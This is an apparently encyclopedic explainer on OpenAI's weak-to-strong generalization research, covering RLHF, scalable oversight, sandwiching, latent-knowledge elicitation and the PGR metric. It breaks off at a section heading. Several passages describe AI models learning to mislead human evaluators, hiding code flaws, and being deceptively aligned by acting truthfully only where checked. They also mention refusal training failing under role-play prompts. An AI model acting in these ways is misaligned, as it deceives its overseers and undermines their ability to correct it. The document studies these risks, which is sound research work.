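# Weak-to-strong generalization: the OpenAI Superalignment team's first research programme and what other researchers made of it

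## Supervising models more capable than people: the problem in mid-2023

Weak-to-strong generalization is an effect in machine learning in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers performs better than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and proposed it as a way to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The paper was the first from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 and disbanded in May 2024. The supervision problem predates the team and follows from the way developers train language models. By mid-2023, researchers had already proposed several ways to address it.

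### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts well what comes next. The result, called a base model, holds a great deal of information about the world, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

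To make the model do a particular job, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In the simplest case, each example comes with a label, the answer the model should give, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Correct labels are called ground truth. Labels can come from a careless person or another model, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them whether they are right or wrong.

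Open-ended requests rarely have a single right answer to use as a label, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from people's preferences instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm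 adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback worked better than its inventors had expected. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that the training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into pretraining GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. So little training probably brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation, rather than teaching it much that was new.

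### Where human feedback runs out

The procedure depends on the contractors being able to tell a good response from a bad one. OpenAI called this dependence a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF in the same 2022 document, and warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

Burns and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer can still rate the response, and the reward model will learn from that rating. If the code has a flaw that no reviewer can see, an answer that doesn't mention the flaw will probably score higher than one that admits it. Training will then favour leaving such flaws unmentioned, even though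 nobody intended it.

Jan Leike, who co-led the new team, gave a similar account in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said that RLHF reinforces what the evaluator believes to be true, and that the model may have better information than the evaluator. He also said that if AI systems did the work of millions of people, nobody could read all of it, let alone comment in detail.

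In mid-2023 the problem was mostly a forecast, since people could still check most of what deployed models produced. Some direct evidence came a year later. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, against known correct answers. In 150 hours of human study, it found that models learned to convince people of wrong answers under ordinary, widely accepted reward signals that nobody had designed to produce deception.

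### Strengthening the judge

Most existing proposals tried to give the human evaluator more help. They are usually called scalable oversight, which Leike defined for Filan as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks.

Critique is the simplest of these. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write critical comments on summaries of texts. The comments helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead. OpenAI reported that people found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries, on average, when they read the comments. But the study also suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, which would leave evaluators uninformed where they most need help.

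In debate, a model argues for and against a proposed answer and a human judge decides. Training rewards each side for defeating the other, which encourages each to expose the other's errors. Decomposition splits a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. For example, an evaluator can judge the summary of a long book by reading model-written summaries of its chapters instead of reading the book. In recursive reward modelling, OpenAI's main direction in 2022, people train models to help them evaluate other models, and repeat this at several levels.

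Burns and colleagues pointed out that all of this depends on either being able to break the task into parts or being able to check an answer more easily than produce one. Leike thought checking was easier for a very wide range of tasks, and gave the example of choosing a good smartphone, which is far easier than making one. It is less clear whether this holds for a million lines of code. OpenAI also acknowledged that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant.

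### Sandwiching

It was also unclear how to test any such technique, because if nobody can judge the model's output, nobody can judge whether the oversight succeeded. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this, using health advice as an example. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of medical text and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on an internet forum, but by default it wrote like one of them. She suggested picking a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for a method by which the first group can reproduce the second group's judgments. For instance, people who cannot program might train a coding model, which researchers would compare with one trained by expert engineers.

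*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this "sandwiching" idea into an experimental design. The non-experts may use the model however they like but get no help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. If the non-experts fail, the researchers revise the technique and start again. The aim is a technique that works at the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade the results of a model that surpasses all human experts.

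Their first experiment was a relaxed version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions, or from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question. They could consult a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that was often wrong.

| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
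| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together did better than either alone but still fell short of experts. The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one further participant on each task who did so well unaided that the sandwiching setup no longer applied. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, feedback that real oversight of a superhuman model would lack. Most worryingly, when the assisted group's combined answer to an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

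One reader of Cotra's post doubted that the approach would get far without new ideas. The reader argued that business owners who hire lawyers to draft contracts are already in the non-expert's position, and that after centuries of this practice, owners who know the law still get better contracts.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A different line of work looked inside the model. The evaluator may not know whether the code is safe, but that information may be present in the internal computations of the model that wrote it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report such information truthfully. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, which looks for training methods with no conceivable way of failing, and they set out the problem in a thought experiment.

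An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that end with the diamond in its place. But some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture taped over the lens. The video would still look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere.

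The obvious remedy is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer and hope that its answers stay true on difficult ones. Christiano and colleagues described two different reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from watching the video.

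The two give the same answers on the training scenes, because the person is always right about those. They differ only when the camera deceives the person, which is the one case that matters, and no training example covers it. Occasional mistakes by the people who label the scenes would make the problem worse, because the human simulator would reproduce them and so fit the labels better than the truthful reporter. The same worry applies to any scheme in which a capable model learns from a fallible supervisor, including weak-to-strong generalization.

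Christiano and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the worst case and did not have one. Collin Burns, then at the University of California, Berkeley, took an experimental route. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activations using no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each yes-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. After subtracting the average difference between "Yes" and "No" statements, it fits a simple linear function that converts activations into a probability of truth. With *p*⁺ for the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ for the "No" statement, the fitting minimises

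$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the lazy solution of assigning 0.5 to everything, since it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a similar function fitted with correct labels. In a test closer to the worry about dishonest output, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the answers the method read from its activations stayed above 80%.

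The method removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements and treats the next most prominent one as truth, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that it may be something else. A feature that tracks what people believe would pass the consistency test just as well, so the test does not rule out the human simulator.

### The Superalignment team

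OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The company said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and that it had no way to steer or control such a system. It aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, though it said success was not guaranteed. A solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers.

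OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. Leike told Filan that this covered the machines the company could already use and those it had on order. OpenAI made no commitment about later purchases. The announcement is also slightly unclear about who would get the computing power. OpenAI assigns it in one sentence to the team's effort and in another to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which it expected many of its teams to work. The team had about 20 people that July.

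The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a very large scale, and have it, rather than human researchers, work out how to align its more capable successors. To do this, OpenAI wanted a scalable training method, automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes to validate the resulting model, and a stress test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its techniques detected them. Leike pictured AI taking over the work task by task until it did 99% or more of it.

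Filan put the main objection to Leike, which was that a system able to do alignment research must be creative, good at planning and well informed about how AI systems go wrong, and so sounds like a system that would already need to be aligned. Leike answered that it could work on small, well-defined tasks and would not need long-term goals. This is only partly convincing, because deciding which experiment to run next, one of his own examples, seems to require understanding the whole project. OpenAI had conceded in 2022 that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Leike nevertheless gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of success. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the resources and the focus on the problem but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

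For the training method, OpenAI named scalable oversight and generalization. The company wanted to understand and control how models extend human oversight to tasks that people cannot supervise. Leike had once hoped to avoid relying on such generalization, because neural networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar kinds of input. He had planned to have people check a random sample of everything a model did, so that the unchecked cases would resemble the checked ones. By July 2023 Burns had moved to OpenAI and was leading a small group on the problem Leike had hoped to avoid, studying what a model does on hard tasks when its supervisors can judge only the easy ones.

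## Why OpenAI chose small models supervising large ones

Leike told Filan in July 2023 that Burns's group had begun by splitting existing datasets into easy and hard problems. The researchers counted a problem as easy if a small model got it right, and looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. In the paper that followed in December, the small model now stood in for the human supervisor, and the large model learned from its labels, mistakes included.

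### Between theory and current models

Burns and colleagues thought earlier alignment research had left a gap. Some of it addressed superhuman models directly, but only through theory and toy problems. The rest studied people supervising current models, whose work people can mostly judge.

Burns described the trade-off in a workshop talk in December 2023, a few days before the paper came out. Theorists can work on the problems that will matter later, but they lack the experimental feedback behind most of machine learning's progress over the previous decade. Researchers who experiment on models like GPT-4 get that feedback, but they mostly miss the problems that will appear only when models become more capable than their supervisors. Burns wanted the advantages of both approaches. No superhuman model existed to experiment on, and he added that even if one did, researchers would not know how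 to measure whether it was aligned.

Burns and colleagues counted the sandwiching study among the experiments that miss the core problem. That judgment is a little harsh, since the study's participants did consult a model that knew more than they did. But the model did only modestly better than they did on the MMLU questions. Bowman and colleagues had themselves conceded that current systems differ from future ones in ways that often make scalable oversight techniques unnecessary and cumbersome.

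### Lowering the supervisor

Burns and colleagues could not make a model more capable than people, so they used a less capable supervisor instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. They wanted a very large gap between the two models' abilities, and compared it to an eight-year-old teaching a student about to finish school.

The small model is only a stand-in for human supervisors. At an OpenAI event in February 2024, a listener thought OpenAI planned to align a small model and then use it to align a larger one. Burns replied that people would be the weak supervisors in the real case, and he guessed that they would do the job better than a weak model.

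The researchers have the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. They can withhold these answers from the student during training and use them afterwards to measure its accuracy.

The substitution also has practical advantages. Researchers can use any pair of models, including cheap ones, and see how results change as either model grows. They can choose any task that has correct labels. They don't have to recruit anyone, so they get results quickly. And if GPT-3-level supervision were enough to align GPT-4, developers could avoid much of the cost of human feedback.

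Burns and colleagues noted that their setup resembles sandwiching, and cited an earlier proposal to test oversight methods without human participants. Sandwiching requires a model whose ability falls between that of two groups of people, whereas researchers who use two models can make the gap between them almost as wide as they like. The largest model in the paper took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

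Using small models as supervisors sacrifices some realism. A small model may not make the mistakes a person would. It also only provides labels, whereas Bowman's participants could question the assistant, doubt its replies and change their minds. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest current models, to check that the results are similar with human supervisors.

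### Eliciting instead of teaching

Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better than its supervisor because of what it had already learned in pretraining. They argued that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether that code does what the user asked. The supervisor's imperfect examples would then only need to indicate which part of the student's existing knowledge to report, rather than teach it a new ability.

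Pavel Izmailov, who gave the February talk with Burns, made the same point to a listener who worried that human feedback would help less and less as models improved. He thought pretraining should already have given the model a good notion of harmful code, which people only have to draw out. Burns preferred to describe the aim as honesty. He reasoned that a model that is lying should know it is, so training only has to get it to admit this. Another author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, asked whether weak supervision could "summon" such concepts from a strong model, a word that Leike attributed to Sutskever.

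The premise is plausible, but the code example doesn't establish it. A model might write good code by following patterns in the code it has read, without forming a separate judgment about safety that labels could bring out. Human labels would also fit a student that imitates human judgment at least as well as one that reports the truth. Izmailov accepted a milder version of this problem, that if a notion such as "harmful" is ambiguous, human labels may not settle which meaning the student adopts. He hoped that some concepts would be clear enough for the student to learn despite poor labels.

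Burns told the workshop that he had conflicting intuitions about what would happen. Neural networks often generalize in useful ways that nobody planned. His example was in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A strong model might therefore do the task as well as it can, since answering from what it knows seems natural. But it is trained to imitate the weak model's predictions, so it might just as naturally copy them, errors included. Izmailov stated this worry more precisely in February, saying that with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the strong model would make the same predictions as its supervisor.

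OpenAI had already seen fine-tuning generalize well in one case and badly in another. Leike told Filan that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in other languages although its fine-tuning data was almost entirely English. ChatGPT's training to refuse certain requests often failed when a user framed the request as role play. Leike did not know why one generalized and the other didn't, and he thought nobody did. That was a good reason to run the experiment rather than rely on intuition.

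### What makes an experiment informative about future models

It is less obvious that the result would apply to superhuman models. Burns and colleagues discussed this in an appendix on method. They wrote that superalignment is an unusual research problem because people will face it only in the future but have to solve it beforehand, since a single failure could be catastrophic.

The OpenAI team's main requirement was that a setup be analogous to the future problem, meaning that its results should not rest on assumptions that will break down later. Results today would then likely be qualitatively similar to future ones. Nobody can confirm this in advance, so the team asked researchers to list the assumptions behind their results and to check whether the results change when the setup does. The team began doing both. It tested several artificial patterns of labelling error and named two weaknesses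 in its own setup. Future models may find it easier to copy their supervisors' errors, and current models may have seen human-level answers to the test tasks in pretraining. Such checks help, but researchers can only vary the assumptions they have thought of.

The team also wanted techniques that would still make sense for a superhuman model, so they preferred fine-tuning to prompting. Prompting a language model with a few worked examples gets it to predict some useful kind of human text, which is a poor way to elicit knowledge that no human has. They thought fine-tuning encourages the model to output its knowledge, however it acquired it. They offered this as an intuition, and it is open to doubt, because fine-tuning on human labels can also produce a human simulator, a model that predicts what a human would say.

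Finally, the team thought real progress should be of some use with current models, if only by accident. As a milestone, they suggested getting GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision. If the research never produced anything useful, they would suspect it was on the wrong track. But they did not want usefulness to become the goal, and warned that empirical alignment research commonly puts it ahead of relevance to superhuman systems. They also expected to revise the setup if developers stopped building AI from pretrained language models.

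### The place of the method in OpenAI's plan

Burns and colleagues took over the Superalignment team's plan for an automated alignment researcher and set it out in four steps:

1. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine-learning research, including alignment research, make it the goal to align that model well enough to do the work safely.
2. Align it with the most scalable techniques available, such as RLHF, scalable oversight or weak-to-strong generalization.
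3. Validate the result, for example through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings).
4. Use a large amount of computing power to have the model research how to align much more capable systems, and continue from there.

Weak-to-strong generalization is meant for step 2. It is needed this early because Burns and colleagues expected the first automated researcher, which OpenAI had described as "roughly human-level", to be superhuman in important respects. One reason to expect this, which Leike had given Filan, is that AI systems have uneven abilities. The language models of 2023 already knew far more facts than any person but were still poor at arithmetic. A model that matched a human researcher overall would probably be well ahead in parts of the job, and people would struggle to check those parts unaided.

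"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" proposed eliciting only part of what the model knows. It named four judgments that would help most: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether the model has followed an instruction faithfully, and whether code contains vulnerabilities or backdoors. Ideally, such a judgment would be reliable enough to serve as a reward model for training other systems. If it were less reliable, people could still consult it by hand, as an oracle, while they worked on something better. Burns also suggested using such a judgment as a classifier to catch unsafe behaviour while a system is running. The paper recommended eliciting several related judgments and checking that they agree.

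Leike also pointed out, in the method's favour, that an automated researcher only has to be useful to OpenAI. The company could therefore accept an alignment technique that brings out only part of the model's ability, as long as the result is trustworthy. An assistant sold to the public, by contrast, has to compete with other companies' products, so its developer can't accept a technique that makes it much less capable.

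### The assumptions behind the plan

Burns and colleagues thought that alignment plans which look different often depend on much the same assumptions, and that their authors seldom make clear which problems they are solving and which they are assuming away. They listed six assumptions of their own:

- Base models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not be deceptively aligned, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue some other goal later.
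- The concepts that people elicit will hold up when developers train other models against them, or a small amount of such training will be enough.
- A superhuman base model will have some concept, such as honesty, that is sufficient for alignment, that people would endorse if they understood what the model understands, and that is natural enough to the model for people to elicit.
- Takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, will be gradual enough that people can use somewhat superhuman models to finish the alignment work.
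- Moderately superhuman models will be able to solve alignment, so that supervision has to bridge a gap of at most, say, four orders of magnitude of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms).
- Nobody needs to answer the hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning a research model well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The OpenAI team did not claim that these hold by default. They wanted researchers to test them, try to make them true, or prepare in case they are false.

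Experiments with small and large models can help test some of these assumptions. For example, researchers can train a model hard against an elicited reward model and see whether the reward model still favours good answers. They learn much less about deception, because the student in these experiments has no goal to hide. If the assumption about base models were false, the student could answer truthfully wherever its supervisors were able to check and lie elsewhere, and researchers could not detect this from the labels. The plan depends on this assumption more than on any other, because the whole case for elicitation rests on the student having no reason to resist.

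A model that can do alignment research can presumably also do research that makes AI more capable, so it might quickly produce a much stronger successor. Leike gave Filan some grounds for expecting a gradual takeoff. He pointed out that large pretraining runs usually take a few months, during which people could put the existing model to work on alignment. This delay helps only if a few months are enough for that work. Leike also thought that automation would help alignment more than it would help capabilities research, because far fewer people work on alignment. Aschenbrenner was less calm when he later wrote *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected billions of vastly superhuman agents by the end of the decade, and wrote that he was "pretty nervous" about the move from systems on which descendants of current techniques mostly work to much more alien ones.

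Four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000, well within the range of pretraining compute across the paper's models. The paper gives the figure as an example rather than an estimate. It is hard to see how anyone could check it, because a human supervisor has no pretraining compute and so no obvious place on the same scale as the model.

### Five reasons to join

OpenAI had sought newcomers to alignment from the start. In July 2023 it called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. Burns ended his workshop talk with five reasons for newcomers to work on weak-to-strong generalization, and OpenAI also funded research on it through grants.

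He said that the work needs little computing power or preparation, so academics can do it, and that it feels more like normal machine-learning research than any other direction in alignment that he knew of. These two reasons of convenience carry some weight, because he had found that the theoretical work lacked fast and cheap experiments, but they would apply equally to an unimportant problem. His third reason was intellectual interest, because whether a student can outperform its teacher is a natural question even for someone who doesn't care about alignment.

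Burns also called the problem extremely tractable, with plenty of easy improvements left, and told the audience they could do much better than his team. This, too, is partly a point about convenience. It is relevant to the problem's importance only to the extent that progress on small models supervising large ones is also progress on people supervising superhuman models, which depends on the analogy between the two.

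Only Burns's last reason is directly about importance. He thought that people would need to align superhuman models, perhaps sooner than they expected, and that this approach was one of the most promising ways to do it. He had helped create MMLU as a test that would stay difficult, but by his account models had solved it after three years. That supports his view that the problem is urgent, but not his view that this approach is promising.

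The experiments are convenient because researchers can measure the student's accuracy against correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. During the talk, an audience member asked how those people would know that the model had generalized as they intended. Burns called it an excellent question without an obvious answer. He suspected that researchers could estimate the quality of the generalization without labels by checking whether the training allows only one way of generalizing or several that lead to very different predictions. If there were several, he said, people should probably not trust the model.

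## How the experiment works and what performance gap recovered measures

Burns and colleagues compare the small supervisor and its large student with a strong ceiling, which is another copy of the large model, this one trained on correct labels. The student usually scores between the other two on the same test questions. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling's that the student closes.

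### Three models and one dataset

On language tasks, the procedure has six steps:

1. Split the training questions in half, keeping questions about the same passage together.
2. Fine-tune the small model on the first half, with correct labels.
3. Have the small model label the second half. For each question, record the probability it gives to "yes".
4. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, using those probabilities as labels.
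5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels.
6. Test all three models on new questions and score them against the correct answers.

The split matters because a model tends to remember examples it has trained on. If the small model labelled those, it would probably repeat many of the correct answers it had seen, and the student would get better labels than its supervisor could produce for new questions.

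Because the labels are probabilities, a hesitant 0.55 and a confident 0.99 reach the student as different labels. The student learns by minimising cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of *q* and the student gives it *p*, the error on that question is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, that is, when the student copies the supervisor exactly.

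Burns and colleagues trained the student with two passes through the data. They chose when to stop by checking how well the student matched the supervisor's labels on a separate set of questions. Stopping when the student did best against the correct labels would have given higher scores, but they considered that cheating.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" does not specify which half of the data the ceiling model trains on. In the released code, the original script uses the second half, so that the student and the ceiling train on the same questions with different labels. A later script uses the first half, which saves computation because one model can then serve as both a ceiling and a supervisor for a larger model.

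### What "GPT-2-level" means

All the language models in the paper's experiments are base models from what Burns and colleagues call the GPT-4 family. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size. The experiments do not use GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 themselves. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from the GPT-4 family that is roughly as capable as GPT-2.

Using the same model family for the student and its supervisor rules out a difference in pretraining data as the reason the student does better. It also makes the two more alike than a person and a language model would be.

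### Three kinds of task

The language tasks come from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes/no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for example, becomes two items, one pairing the question with the right answer and the other with a wrong answer. The answer to about half the items is "yes", so guessing scores 50%. The paper's graphs identify the datasets only by number, for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how the results differed by subject.

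The chess puzzles come from lichess.org. The model's input is the moves of a game up to the puzzle position, and it has to output the best next move, which is harder than answering yes or no. The supervisor's label is its single most likely move, with no probability attached. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, and the researchers tested on 5,000. The models' pretraining data already included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, but those games record the moves people played rather than the best ones.

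The third task uses the comparisons with which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contains a conversation and two possible replies, and the correct label is whichever reply a person preferred. The model gives the replies scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the probability that the second is better is

$$\sigma(s_2-s_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_2-s_1)}}$$

"Ground truth" is an awkward term here because it means a person's opinion. A student that matched it perfectly would reproduce human judgment rather than surpass it. Burns and colleagues did not use these reward models to train an assistant. They assumed that the goal was to predict preferences accurately.

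### The formula

PGR is calculated from the three test scores:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it reaches the ceiling. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor and exceeds 1 if it beats the ceiling.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, pointed out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. A high PGR therefore requires the student to imitate its supervisor rather poorly, even though its training rewards imitation.

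The formula works with any measure of performance. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, while EleutherAI used a measure of how well a model ranks "yes" items above "no" items. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, used prediction error and divided the student's reduction in error by the ceiling's. PGRs based on different measures are not directly comparable. Otherwise the method has changed little, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the same steps and formula two years later.

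### A worked example with images

Burns and colleagues also ran a small experiment on image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two more capable networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Because this pretraining did not include the answers to any classification task, the experiment avoids pretraining leakage.

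AlexNet labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The researchers left the DINO networks unchanged and used 40,000 images to train a linear layer on top of each. They tested the result on another 10,000.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Student's gain over supervisor | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
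| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

For ViT-B/8, the calculation is

$$\frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 41.5\%$$

The ViT-B/8 student is clearly the better classifier, but the ResNet-50 student has the higher PGR because its ceiling is only 63.7%. PGR measures each student's improvement over AlexNet as a share of the improvement it would have made if trained on correct labels.

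### How far to trust a PGR

The instructions that accompany Burns and colleagues' code give different figures for the same experiment. AlexNet again scores 56.6%, but the ResNet-50 student scores 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and the ViT-B/8 student scores 66.6% against a ceiling of 74.0%. PGR is then about 67% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/8. Compared with the figures above, the ViT-B/8 student's accuracy is 2.4 points higher and its ceiling is 0.9 points lower, which raises PGR by 16 points. The instructions warn that results may vary because of randomness.

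Performance gap recovered (PGR) is more sensitive to small changes in scores when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions the supervisor scores 70%, the student 71% and the ceiling 72%. PGR is 50%. But each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the student could easily have scored 70% or 72% on a different 1,000 questions, which would change PGR to 0% or 100% if the other scores stayed the same. If the ceiling had been 70%, the formula would divide by zero. With a gap of 20 points, a one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by only 5 points.

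The effect appears in published results even when the gap is wide. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student had an accuracy of 77.5% (±0.9 points) and a PGR of 42.1% (±4.2 points), which implies a gap of about 21 points. The margin on PGR seems to reflect only the uncertainty in the student's score, so any uncertainty in the other two scores would add to it.

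Researchers deal with this partly by leaving cases out. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because all three models were almost perfect on them, and one of its graphs cuts off some extremely low PGRs. Burns and colleagues' plotting code drops any pair in which the large model, trained on correct labels, fails to beat the small one. It then takes the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. These are reasonable choices, but a pair still counts when the large model beats the small one only very slightly, however noisy the resulting PGR.

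PGR can also rise without any improvement in the student. If the researchers had trained the ViT-B/8 ceiling badly and it had reached only 70%, the same student would have had a PGR of 57% instead of 41.5%. The ceiling shows what one training method brings out with a limited number of labels, though Burns and colleagues describe it as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". On a subset of the language tasks, full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82% accuracy, while training only a linear layer averaged 72%. The ceiling may also be too high for judging methods that only elicit existing knowledge. Correct labels can teach the large model things it did not know, and such methods could never recover that part of the gap.

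In at least one case, Burns and colleagues kept the comparison fair by giving the ceiling model the same extra training as the student before they calculated PGR. This training, on the ChatGPT conversations, had helped both the student and models that learned from correct labels.

The formula leaves out two other comparisons that matter in practice. The first is with the large model before any fine-tuning. On the chess puzzles, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, and PGR alone would not show this. The second is with the large model trained on the correct labels that were used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a second ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained directly on the available correct labels by the error of the student. If the ratio is below 1, it would be better to train the strong model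 on those labels than to use the weak supervisor.

That option would not exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate, and PGR could not be calculated either, since all three of its scores require correct answers. EleutherAI concluded that somebody would still have to verify how a superhuman model had generalized, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

Even where correct answers exist, PGR doesn't show which questions the student gets wrong. Two students could both score 70% under a supervisor that scores 60%, one making its own mistakes throughout the test and the other wrong only where its supervisor was wrong. They would have the same PGR, although the second has copied some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often student and supervisor agree.

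PGR also does not measure intentions. A student that answers truthfully only where people can check could have the same PGR as an honest one. For OpenAI's purpose, this limitation is more serious than noise, because larger tests and repeated runs would not remove it.

### Tuning against the test

Another problem is that researchers who try many versions of a method and keep the one with the highest PGR are using the correct answers to choose the method, even if the student never sees those answers. Part of the chosen version's score may then be due to luck on those particular tests.

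Burns and colleagues acknowledged checking their results against the correct answers many times as they developed their methods. As a precaution, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. They adjusted the training settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. If a method developed on some tasks also works on the others, and on a larger model, its success is less likely to be an accident of tuning.

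Holding out some language tasks is a sensible but limited precaution, because those tasks have the same yes/no format as the rest and the paper mentions no held-out tasks for chess or the preference data. Repeated checking became a bigger concern when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on the problem with PGR as their target.

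## What the December 2023 experiments found

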